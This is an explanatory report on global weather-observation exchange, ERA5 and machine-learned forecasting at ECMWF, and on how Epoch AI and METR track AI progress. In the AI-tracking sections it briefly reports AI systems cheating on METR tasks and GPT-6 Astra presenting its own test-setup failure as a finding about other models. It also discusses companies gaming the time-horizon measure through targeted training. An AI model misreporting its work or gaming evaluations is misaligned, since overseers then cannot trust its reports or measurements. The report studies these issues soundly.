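### What filling the gaps would be worth

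The economic case rests largely on a 2021 estimate by Kull and co-authors, from the World Bank, the WMO and the Met Office, of $5 billion a year in benefits. They first estimated that weather forecasts are worth at least about $162 billion a year to farming, energy, transport, disaster protection and other uses. They then estimated how much extra surface observations would improve the forecasts, using Met Office calculations of how much different observations reduce forecast errors.

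The claimed gain is only about 3 per cent of the total value of forecasts. WMO (2021) reports a return of at least $26 per dollar invested, which implies a cost of roughly $200 million a year.

The estimate is weakest where it converts accuracy into money. A slightly better forecast is worth nothing to a farmer who never receives it or cannot act on it, and the total value of forecasts is uncertain. But even if the benefit were only a tenth of the estimate, each dollar spent would return $2.60.

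ECMWF has since tested the effect on forecasts more directly by simulating the observations that new stations would provide. Its *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (2026) reports that these observations could reduce forecast uncertainty by more than 30 per cent in parts of Africa and by up to 20 per cent in the Pacific islands, with smaller reductions elsewhere.

SOFF presents the same result as a 30 per cent cut in forecast errors in Africa. That is a stronger claim, because the result concerns uncertainty, which is the system's own estimate of its likely error. Real stations may also do worse than the simulated ones, which never break down. SOFF also mentions gains in 12-hour forecasts, and its committee has asked for further experiments on forecasts one to five days ahead. Until those are done, there is better evidence for improved local forecasts over the next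 day than for a large benefit to Europe a week later.

### A new information system

The WMO is also replacing the hub-based telecommunication network of the 1960s with WIS 2.0. In the new system, a national centre puts its observations online and sends out a short notice that they are available. Anyone subscribed to these notices can then download the data.

The design follows the two categories of the 2021 policy. Shared servers keep copies of core data for everyone, so a thousand users do not overload a small country's connection. The national centre can keep recommended data on its own server and may ask users to accept conditions first.

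The new system runs on ordinary computers and open standards, which makes it cheaper to join. By October 2025, WMO counted 67 members connected to it, more than twice as many as in 2023. In North America, Central America and the Caribbean, 64 per cent of members were connected, but only 18 per cent were in the South-West Pacific, which has one of the worst shortages of observations.

In November 2026 the WMO's Infrastructure Commission approved technical regulations for the system. WMO (2026) reports that the commission also backed further work on preserving climate data and began the next phase of a standard for collecting data from instruments. Equipment from different manufacturers often produces data in different formats, so a weather service may need separate software for each. These decisions make exchange easier for countries that have data to send, but they do not fund any stations.

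### Cuts and restrictions since 2025

Some of the recent losses have been in rich countries. In February and March 2025 the US National Weather Service, short of staff after federal job cuts, suspended balloon launches at Kotzebue in Alaska, Omaha in Nebraska and Rapid City in South Dakota. It also reduced six other stations from two launches a day to one. The changes eliminated 12 launches a day, about one in fifteen of the US total.

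The effect on global forecasts was probably small. Bormann and colleagues found that leaving out all data from balloons, ground stations, buoys and aircraft raised northern three-day errors by 10 per cent, and a dozen missing balloons can account for only a small fraction of that. But the central United States matters more than its share of launches suggests, because storms often develop there before moving east. Local forecasters also use the soundings directly to judge whether severe thunderstorms are likely.

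Researchers could answer the question more clearly with a data denial experiment, rerunning forecasts without these soundings for a year in which all the balloons flew. A drop in forecast scores after the cuts would not settle it, just as a drop in 2020 did not settle the dispute over aircraft data.

International funding is under pressure as well. In October 2025, Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reported staff cuts at the WMO during a financial crisis. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3 Research and systematic observation* expressed concern about declining support for long-term observations, particularly ground-based ones, and for the Global Climate Observing System. The United States has pledged $13.3 million to SOFF since the fund began, but was not among the six countries that made new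 pledges in 2025.

Security laws also limit the exchange of weather data. In October 2023 China's Ministry of State Security announced that it had inspected more than 3,000 weather stations with foreign links and found hundreds that were sending data abroad illegally. It said some were near military sites and others were in grain-growing areas, where their readings could help foreigners estimate the harvest.

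This need not conflict with the WMO's policy. China exchanges observations through its national weather service, and the WMO lists the Chinese data policy among its examples for other members. The ministry's campaign concerned stations outside that official channel. But private stations and dense local networks are a growing source of weather data, and a government that regards them as a security risk can withhold their readings from other countries without breaking the rule on core data.

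### When a member does not comply

The WMO has very little power to enforce these rules. In *Innovating ways to support developing countries in closing their basic weather*, SOFF's director, Repnik (2026), describes the basic network as mandatory, but the WMO cannot fine a country or send inspectors to take over its stations. The Convention also still lets a member opt out of a decision if it gives its reasons.

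Resolution 40 contained one specific penalty, which let a weather service stop sending additional data to a country that ignored the conditions on them, for example by letting a company resell them abroad. This protected the owners of additional data but gave no remedy against a country that failed to share its essential data.

The 2021 policy relies on monitoring instead. The Executive Council oversees compliance, and the secretary-general reports on how well members carry it out. The WMO's monitoring system also shows which stations are reporting, so a weather service can see where its neighbours fall short. This can embarrass a government that has the means to comply, but it does little to help one that cannot pay for weather balloons.

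The Convention allows the Congress to suspend the rights of a member that fails to meet its obligations. Suspending a country's rights for sharing too little data would usually make little sense. Forecasters would gain no observations, the country might stop sending the few it still provided, and its people could receive worse storm warnings.

For the same reason, forecasting centres do not make their help depend on compliance. Since June 2026 ECMWF has offered the weather services of all WMO members, including those that share almost nothing, a free set of detailed forecast data that they can use to run their own local models. Only SOFF's planned payments for running costs would directly reward countries for delivering data, and a country that stopped reporting would lose them.

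## Open weather archives and machine-learned forecasts, 2018 to 2026

The WMO's rules deal mainly with observations, but ECMWF also gives away ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that it makes from them. In 2022 outsiders with no weather stations or forecasting centre of their own began to train competitive weather models on this archive. By the end of that year the best of these models were beating ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on most measures, and ECMWF then adopted the method.

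### What ERA5 contains

ERA5 describes the atmosphere, the land surface and ocean waves for every hour since January 1940. ECMWF calculates the values on a grid with points 31 kilometres apart, at 137 levels from the ground to a height of 80 kilometres. It publishes each day's data about five days later.

*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the atmospheric part of ERA5 draws on 94.6 billion observations for 1979 to 2019 alone. The number of observations per day rose from about 750,000 in 1979 to 24 million in early 2019. The system could process only six to nine days of past weather per day, so a single run covering 70 years would have taken roughly eight to twelve years. The team instead ran several periods in parallel and joined the results. The data from 1979 onwards take up about 5 petabytes.

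The European Union paid for ERA5 through its Copernicus Climate Change Service, which ECMWF runs on its behalf. But the observations came from nearly every country, and the software came from decades of research that ECMWF's members had funded.

Anyone may copy ERA5, adapt it and sell products based on it. They must credit the source but don't have to share what they build. ECMWF's *OpenIFS Data Hub Access Conditions* sets out these terms, which are those of the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0. This licence replaced an earlier Copernicus one in July 2025, according to a notice on ECMWF's user forum, but the data were already free under the earlier licence.

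### Learning to predict the next six hours

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts the values until the network's output resembles the weather in the archive:

1. The computer takes the weather at one moment from ERA5, such as noon on 3 March 1995.
2. The network calculates a forecast for six o'clock that evening.
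3. The computer compares this forecast with what ERA5 contains for six o'clock.
4. It changes the adjustable values slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with other dates.

ECMWF's model learned from about 40 years of ERA5, according to Chantry (2025), in *AI for the Earth System*, a presentation by the head of the centre's machine-learning work. Forty years of hourly data contain about 350,000 pairs of moments six hours apart. If $x_t$ is the weather at hour $t$ and $g_\theta(x_t)$ is the change that the network predicts over the next six hours, training in its simplest form looks for the values $\theta$ that minimise

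$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \left\lVert x_t + g_\theta(x_t) - x_{t+6} \right\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs.

To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own six-hour forecast as the new starting point and repeats the step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, while ECMWF's physics-based model needs 1,600 steps of nine minutes each. The early machine-learned models also included much less information about the atmosphere. ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* notes that they used about 13 atmospheric levels and did not represent clouds explicitly.

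Training a network to minimise squared errors teaches it to predict averages. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, and each is equally likely. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 millimetres in both towns the other half, so its squared errors add up to 400 on average. A forecast of 10 millimetres for both towns always scores 200, so the network learns to predict that, even though neither town will get 10 millimetres. This is why the first models produced smooth maps and underestimated extremes. ECMWF later trained an ensemble directly on the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards a realistic spread of outcomes.

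### What the archive cost

Chantry gives the cost of each stage in System Billing Units, which ECMWF uses to charge for time on its computers:

| Task | Units | Equivalent in physics-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Producing ERA5, once | 15 billion | About 83,000 |
| One physics-based forecast | 180,000 | 1 |
| One machine-learned forecast | 0.3 | 1/600,000 |

ECMWF could have run four physics-based forecasts a day for 57 years with the 15 billion units of computing it used to build the ERA5 archive. Machine-learned forecasts use almost no computing by comparison, so replacing about 83,000 physics-based forecasts with them would save as much computing as the archive required. A centre that ran an ensemble of 50 forecasts four times a day would replace that many in 14 months, if each had previously used 180,000 units. This estimate leaves out the computing needed to train the model and to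 make the analysis that each forecast starts from. ECMWF also had other reasons to build ERA5, such as climate monitoring, so the companies that trained models on it supplied none of the 15 billion units.

Chantry puts the energy saving from a machine-learned forecast at about 1,000 times, far below the ratio of 600,000 to 1. That ratio is in billing units, which measure processor time multiplied by a fixed factor. *How to compute SBUs usage on ECMWF cca/ccb* (valcap74, 2017) explains the calculation for an older ECMWF computer. A minute on one kind of processor can use far more electricity, and do far more arithmetic, than a minute on another.

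Running times are a better guide to energy use. A physics-based forecast takes about 30 minutes on around 50 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), or about 1,500 node-minutes. The machine-learned forecast takes about three minutes on a single graphics processor. The physics-based forecast therefore uses about 500 times as much machine time, and would use about 1,000 times as much energy if a node drew twice as much power as the graphics processor.

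### From experiment to daily forecasts

In 2018 Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF published the first paper on replacing the whole medium-range model with a neural network trained on reanalysis data. ECMWF also helped create WeatherBench, the 2020 forerunner of *WeatherBench 2*, to give researchers a common dataset for training and comparing such models. But ECMWF and other centres regarded the approach as a testing ground for new techniques, and few people there expected it to replace physics-based models in daily forecasting. They worked mostly on using neural networks to speed up or correct parts of the existing models.

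Outsiders took the idea further:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Ryan Keisler, working without an institution, trains a network that beats the main American model |
| A week later | The chipmaker NVIDIA presents the first model trained on a grid as fine as ERA5's |
| November 2022 | The Chinese company Huawei reports that its Pangu-Weather model beats ECMWF's on most variables |
| December 2022 | Google DeepMind reports a similar result for GraphCast, with more thorough tests |
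| October 2023 | ECMWF starts experimental daily forecasts with its own model, AIFS |
| February 2025 | AIFS becomes part of ECMWF's operational service |
| July 2025 | ECMWF adds an AIFS ensemble |

Meteorologists had two good reasons to doubt the results of 2022. The companies had started their forecasts from ERA5, which includes observations that arrive too late for a real forecast. Smooth forecasts also tend to get scores that overstate their quality. In early 2023 ECMWF therefore began to run the companies' models every day from its own operational analysis and publish the charts. Both effects explained part of the advantage, but a substantial improvement remained. Rémi Lam, who developed GraphCast, recalls in Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe’s Top Forecaster* (2025) that its success surprised even the team at DeepMind.

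ECMWF started a four-year machine-learning project that summer and in turn built AIFS on the designs that Keisler and DeepMind had published. It has since released the model and its code, and more than a dozen European partners share the underlying software, Anemoi. Germany's weather service used Anemoi to build a model it now runs daily.

As of 2026, ECMWF's machine-learned model, AIFS, can forecast about half a day further ahead than its physics-based model with the same accuracy. Chantry (2026), in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*, adds that it gives 12 hours' more warning of tropical cyclones, and that the ensemble version is also more accurate for surface temperature. The first operational version of AIFS predicted cyclone tracks much better than the physics-based model but seriously underestimated cyclones' strength. The physics-based model still provides many more kinds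 of output, and ECMWF keeps it partly as a backup for events with few precedents in the archive, such as a large volcanic eruption.

### Opening the forecasts themselves

ERA5 was free for years while ECMWF still charged for its latest forecasts. In December 2019 its members approved a gradual move to open data, with 2026 as the target. ECMWF later announced that it would finish a year early, on 1 October 2025, by putting its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts under the same licence as ERA5 and ending the charge for data.

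Meteorological Technology International reported that anyone could download a selection of ECMWF forecasts for free at a resolution of 25 kilometres, and that 9-kilometre data would follow in 2026, with a two-hour delay. Users who want the full catalogue, or faster and more reliable delivery, may still have to pay for the service. ECMWF's models produce more than 400 terabytes a day, far more than it could send to everyone.

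ECMWF's members gave up a useful source of income. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, 2026) reports that data charges had brought about €135 million into ECMWF's budget. It gives the period as 2008 to 2025 in one place and 2014 to 2025 in another, so the average was either €7.5 million or about €11 million a year. Members broadly supported open data, but few would promise to pay higher contributions if the income disappeared.

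ECMWF therefore lowered the charges in yearly steps and checked the effect each time. The losses were always smaller than it had forecast. In the six months after the change, more than 93 per cent of paying organisations kept a service agreement, and fewer than 25 of over 480 left. Many customers spent what they had saved on better service. Pidduck and colleagues, who all work or used to work for ECMWF, report customer numbers but not revenue, and some of the customers who stayed may have been waiting for a contract to expire. The net cost to members is still unknown.

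Free machine-learned forecasts may also weaken the remaining business. AIFS finishes earlier in the day than the physics-based model, and anyone with a suitable processor can run it at home. A customer who can get a better forecast for free has less reason to pay for fast delivery of the physics-based one.

The old licence had also been expensive to enforce. Customers could share products such as charts fairly freely, but they could pass on products from which the original data could be recovered only to clearly identified third parties under controlled conditions. Some firms made trivial changes to the numbers to get round the rule, and their competitors reported them. Shipping companies could not send forecasts to their own fleets. ECMWF has dropped these restrictions, while Google has adopted almost the same ones for the experimental forecasts from its WeatherNext models. An open licence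 lets a company build on public data and then restrict the result, which is a weaker bargain than the exchange of observations, where each country expects something back.

### Did open data cause the advance?

ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution* describes ERA5 as the default training data for most of the world's leading models. ECMWF has an interest in saying so, but the models do depend on ERA5. Without such an archive, a company would have needed decades of observations, a data assimilation system and an enormous amount of computing before it could train a model.

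This is evidence that the archive had to exist, but not that it had to be free. Huawei and Google could easily have afforded a licence. Insurance Journal reports that firms in insurance, agriculture and media paid an average of about €36,000 a year for ECMWF data shortly before the charges ended. An individual such as Keisler might not have paid that for an experiment. The American and Japanese governments also produce global reanalyses, so companies would have had alternatives if ECMWF had not shared ERA5.

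The timing suggests that data alone were not enough. ECMWF had full access to its own archives, and CEDA's *Change to ECMWF-ERA data usage licencing* (2016) records that a new licence that year opened ECMWF's earlier reanalyses to commercial users of a British data centre. Yet nobody produced a competitive model until 2022. In the meantime, chipmakers had developed much faster processors for neural networks, programmers had released free software for training them, and researchers had found better designs while working on other problems. The data had also improved, because ERA5 had replaced an older archive that used an 80-kilometre grid. No experiment has separated these causes. Training one network on several archives would measure the value of better data, but not the value of making them freely available.

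The best argument for openness is that ECMWF had the data, the computers and a published paper on the idea in 2018, yet others did the decisive work. Free access let people with different skills try something experts considered unpromising, and a common archive made their results easy to compare. Openness probably brought the advance forward, though nobody can estimate well by how much. The opening of October 2025 played no part, because AIFS was already in daily use by then.

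### What the newcomers still need

A machine-learned model needs a starting point for every forecast, and AIFS and the companies' models use an analysis that a public centre has made with a physics-based system. Physics-based systems also produce the training data. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that ECMWF has begun work on a successor to ERA5, again with EU funding. The machine-learned models have therefore replaced only the step from the analysis to the forecast, and still rely on public institutions for the earlier stages.

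Some researchers are trying to replace those stages too. An ECMWF prototype called GraphDOP learns to predict future observations directly from current ones, without an analysis or a reanalysis. Another group trains its model on ERA5 but needs no analysis to make a forecast. In late 2025 ECMWF reported that GraphDOP produced reasonable forecasts but was still less accurate than the physics-based system. It also thought machine learning would probably handle the whole process eventually.

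If that happens, a company could make global forecasts without waiting for ECMWF's analysis. It would then need observations within hours from thousands of stations and dozens of satellites that it does not own, and a government that stopped sharing its observations would directly harm the company's forecasts.

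## Public tracking of AI progress, 2017 to 2026

A weather forecast starts from an analysis of the atmosphere's current state. People who forecast AI progress similarly need to know what the latest systems can do, how quickly they have improved and how much computing power went into them. No agreement between governments obliges anyone to report this information. A few trend trackers, organisations that publish regular measurements of AI, piece it together from public information and their own tests.

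### A yearly report and a set of databases

The AI Index, which Stanford University has published since 2017, has the widest scope. Each year it compiles figures on research, benchmark scores, investment, jobs, laws and public opinion, mostly from other sources. It is a good record, but AI can change a lot in a year. The 2025 edition reported that the best AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. Annual figures don't show how such a rise unfolded during the year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the American research organisation RAND, warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

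Epoch AI, a research institute founded in 2022, updates its figures throughout the year. Its public databases cover AI models, chip sales, data centres and AI companies, among other subjects. For models, one of the main quantities is the amount of arithmetic used in training. A common approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of adjustable values in the network and $D$ the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Meta published both numbers for its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. With 405 billion values and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's own figure.

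Many companies now publish neither number. Researchers then have to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the training run. If the number of chips and the length of the run are each known only to within a factor of two, the estimate is known only to within a factor of four.

Data centres are easier to observe because they are large and need planning permission. Epoch AI studies satellite images and building permits, and can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment outside. As with weather satellites, this doesn't require the cooperation of those being observed. But chips and buildings are only inputs, and forecasters also need to know what the resulting systems can do.

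### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because its score distinguishes between models only after they stop failing nearly every task and before they pass nearly every task. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October on eight benchmarks that Epoch AI had recently reviewed. Epoch AI verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

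Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

1. Researchers collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the tests.
2. They assume that each model has a single level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability.
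3. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.
4. The researchers fix the scale by assigning set values to two reference models.

If $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$ and $\alpha_b$ its slope, the expected score is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 per cent on it. Take three invented models and two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1:

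| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 88% | 4 |

If model A's capability is set to zero, the easier benchmark's difficulty is also zero, and B's score of 88 per cent puts B two units higher. Since B scores 50 per cent on the harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is 2, and C's capability must be 4. Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but B's scores on both benchmarks put them on the same scale. The formula also predicts that A would score 12 per cent on the harder benchmark.

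In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The overall ranking does not hold for every kind of work. On separate versions of the index, Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

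Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, which ties it with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and is two points higher than Lee's figure. The most likely reason for the difference is that adding new benchmark results can change the estimate for an existing model. The difference is as large as the gap between first and second place in Lee's figures, so a lead of a point or two means little.

The scale is also least reliable at the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising a score from 98 to 99 per cent counts as the same gain in capability as raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, so a few badly written questions can change the result. The index can show that one model is probably better than another, but its units have no natural meaning. Claiming that progress has doubled in speed therefore requires assuming that a point near 160 represents the same advance as a point near 100.

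### From a success curve to a time horizon

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes in half its attempts. The paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

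METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describe the current procedure:

1. Researchers assemble about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person one second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. They pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length.
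3. The AI system attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Staff look for runs in which the system cheated and correct the scores.
4. A computer fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

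where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two systems can share a horizon of four hours and still differ a good deal in reliability:

| Length of task | Success rate with β = 1 | Success rate with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
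| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The system with the steeper curve has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour, compared with 15 minutes for the other. METR publishes both the 50 and 80 per cent horizons for this reason.

Many tasks resemble one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers repeatedly draw random samples of families, tasks and attempts, refit the curve each time, and report the range that contains 95 per cent of the results.

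The term "time horizon" often misleads people. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, explained for METR (2026) that it does not mean how long an AI system can work on its own. A system usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. It also does not pass exactly half of all tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

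The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an employee who knows the project could. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because a computer has to be able to score them. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, the research notes on its website, found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of a set of AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes the tasks as unrealistic, and the sample of human workers as small and biased.

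### When systems outgrow the tasks

By early 2026 the best systems could do most of the tasks. METR estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve-fitting and lowered the figure to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the 95 per cent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the collection. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or at least a year of progress at the pace of 2025.

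The evidence on the longest tasks was thin. Only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 in at least one of six attempts, and four of them in all six.

METR also tested how far the 12-hour estimate depends on choices in the analysis:

| Change | Estimate for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
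| Use another reasonable curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |

Better results on short tasks would lower Opus 4.6's horizon, which seems odd. The model occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. A flatter curve also falls more slowly on longer tasks, so it crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length.

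Every change in the table lowers the estimate, so 12 hours is probably somewhat high for this set of tasks. But Cotra points out that AI agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures, because all models are tested on the same tasks, with the same errors in task length.

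On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, estimating its time horizon at 16 hours or more with a very wide interval. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The version tested was notably weaker than the one Anthropic released in April, according to Alexander Barry, who carried out METR's analysis of its modelling choices. The page still listed no newer result in August, which left forecasters without their most intuitive measure of progress while the systems were improving fastest.

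METR could restore it with longer tasks, but these are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than $1 million. The work would also take months, during which the systems keep improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) shows that staff were already building longer tasks in the autumn of 2025, because leading models could complete many of the original tasks.

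Cotra doubts that longer tasks would solve the problem permanently. A one-hour bug fix is hard to divide, but a month-long project usually splits into parts that several people, or several AI agents, can work on at once. A system that can reliably do each part might then complete the whole project, in which case the hours one person would need no longer indicate how hard it is. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed using the time a large team would take instead. In the summer of 2026, METR published notes on other measures, including whether discoveries in mathematics and cybersecurity have sped up.

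AI companies can also make the measure less informative by training for it. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, many of them security puzzles and machine-learning exercises. A company that trained heavily on such exercises could raise its model's horizon by solving one or two more. Companies already have commercial reasons to train for these skills, so the measure may track the skills they work on most and overstate progress elsewhere. METR asked Anthropic about Opus 4.6's unusually high scores on some public tasks, and the company said it had not trained on them.

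### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI has tested its index against ordinary office work. Its staff give AI models tasks from their jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and mark the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100 per cent means Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026 the institute tried six models on 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65 per cent. A person would have had to correct or reject every piece of work, so the score does not mean that the models could do two thirds of the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a finding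 about the models' abilities.

The institute repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the capability index, but Astra averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable.

The most likely explanation is that most benchmarks consist of clearly defined problems whose answers are easy to mark. In the October round, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Two models can be equally good at the first kind of work and differ on the second. However, the gap is uncertain because there were only 11 tasks, all from one small employer. If the work on two of them went from worthless to perfect, the average would rise by 18 points.

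The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on a wider range of jobs, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. When the index first appeared, the best agent met that standard in 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models do substantially better.

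### How forecasters check their predictions

ECMWF can score thousands of forecasts a year against what happened, while forecasters of AI progress have far fewer results to learn from. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Many of the best-known predictions cannot be scored for decades. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116.

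The Forecasting Research Institute ran one of the few large forecasting exercises with scored results. In 2022 it asked 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, about risks to humanity and related trends. By 2025 it could score 38 of the questions, including four about AI passing particular tests. On those four, the specialists had given an average probability of about 25 per cent to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. Both groups had expected slower progress. The specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

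Four questions are a small sample, and the same general advance in AI helped decide all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The institute has since set up a panel of more than 300 experts who regularly answer new questions. This should eventually provide a longer record, though many of the questions concern 2030 or later.

Forecasts over one year have sometimes done better. At the start of 2025, the project AI Digest collected predictions from about 400 people. Their median forecasts of year-end benchmark scores were fairly close, but they predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual revenue.

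Cotra's own forecast failed much faster. On 14 January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. The forecast gave a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours.

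Meteorologists would compare such a forecast with a simple reference. In this field the obvious one is to assume that the trend will continue, but the answer depends on which years the forecaster uses. Cotra calculated these figures from a starting point of five hours:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
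| 2024 and after | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had relied mainly on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which was close to the long-run trend, but now thinks the most recent year's pace would have been a better guide. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* finds a similar speed-up in Epoch AI's index from early 2024, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because companies cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning, one stage of training, so quickly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to METR's results. All four match the past about equally well, but their projections diverge sharply.

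It may never be possible to score Cotra's original forecast properly, because it predicted a value of about 24 hours and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable. A weather forecaster would have the same problem after forecasting 35°C if every thermometer stopped at 30°C. The direction of the error is clear enough, but its size is not, and forecasters need the size to know how far to correct their methods.

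### Who pays for the trackers

No government or group of governments runs these series. Stanford University houses the AI Index, whose supporters have included Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI's main funder has been Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. OpenAI, whose models Epoch AI measures, also paid it for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch AI disclosed this funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark.

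METR depends on donations. In late 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, and says that they have provided access to models and free use of them. An AI company could therefore make METR's work much harder by withdrawing that access, even if donations continued.

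Epoch AI and METR are small organisations. Each had a few dozen employees in 2025, and both were still hiring in 2026. ECMWF, by comparison, has hundreds of staff, and its yearly revenue is more than ten times the $15 million METR was seeking. METR says it measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs and at least one or two weeks.

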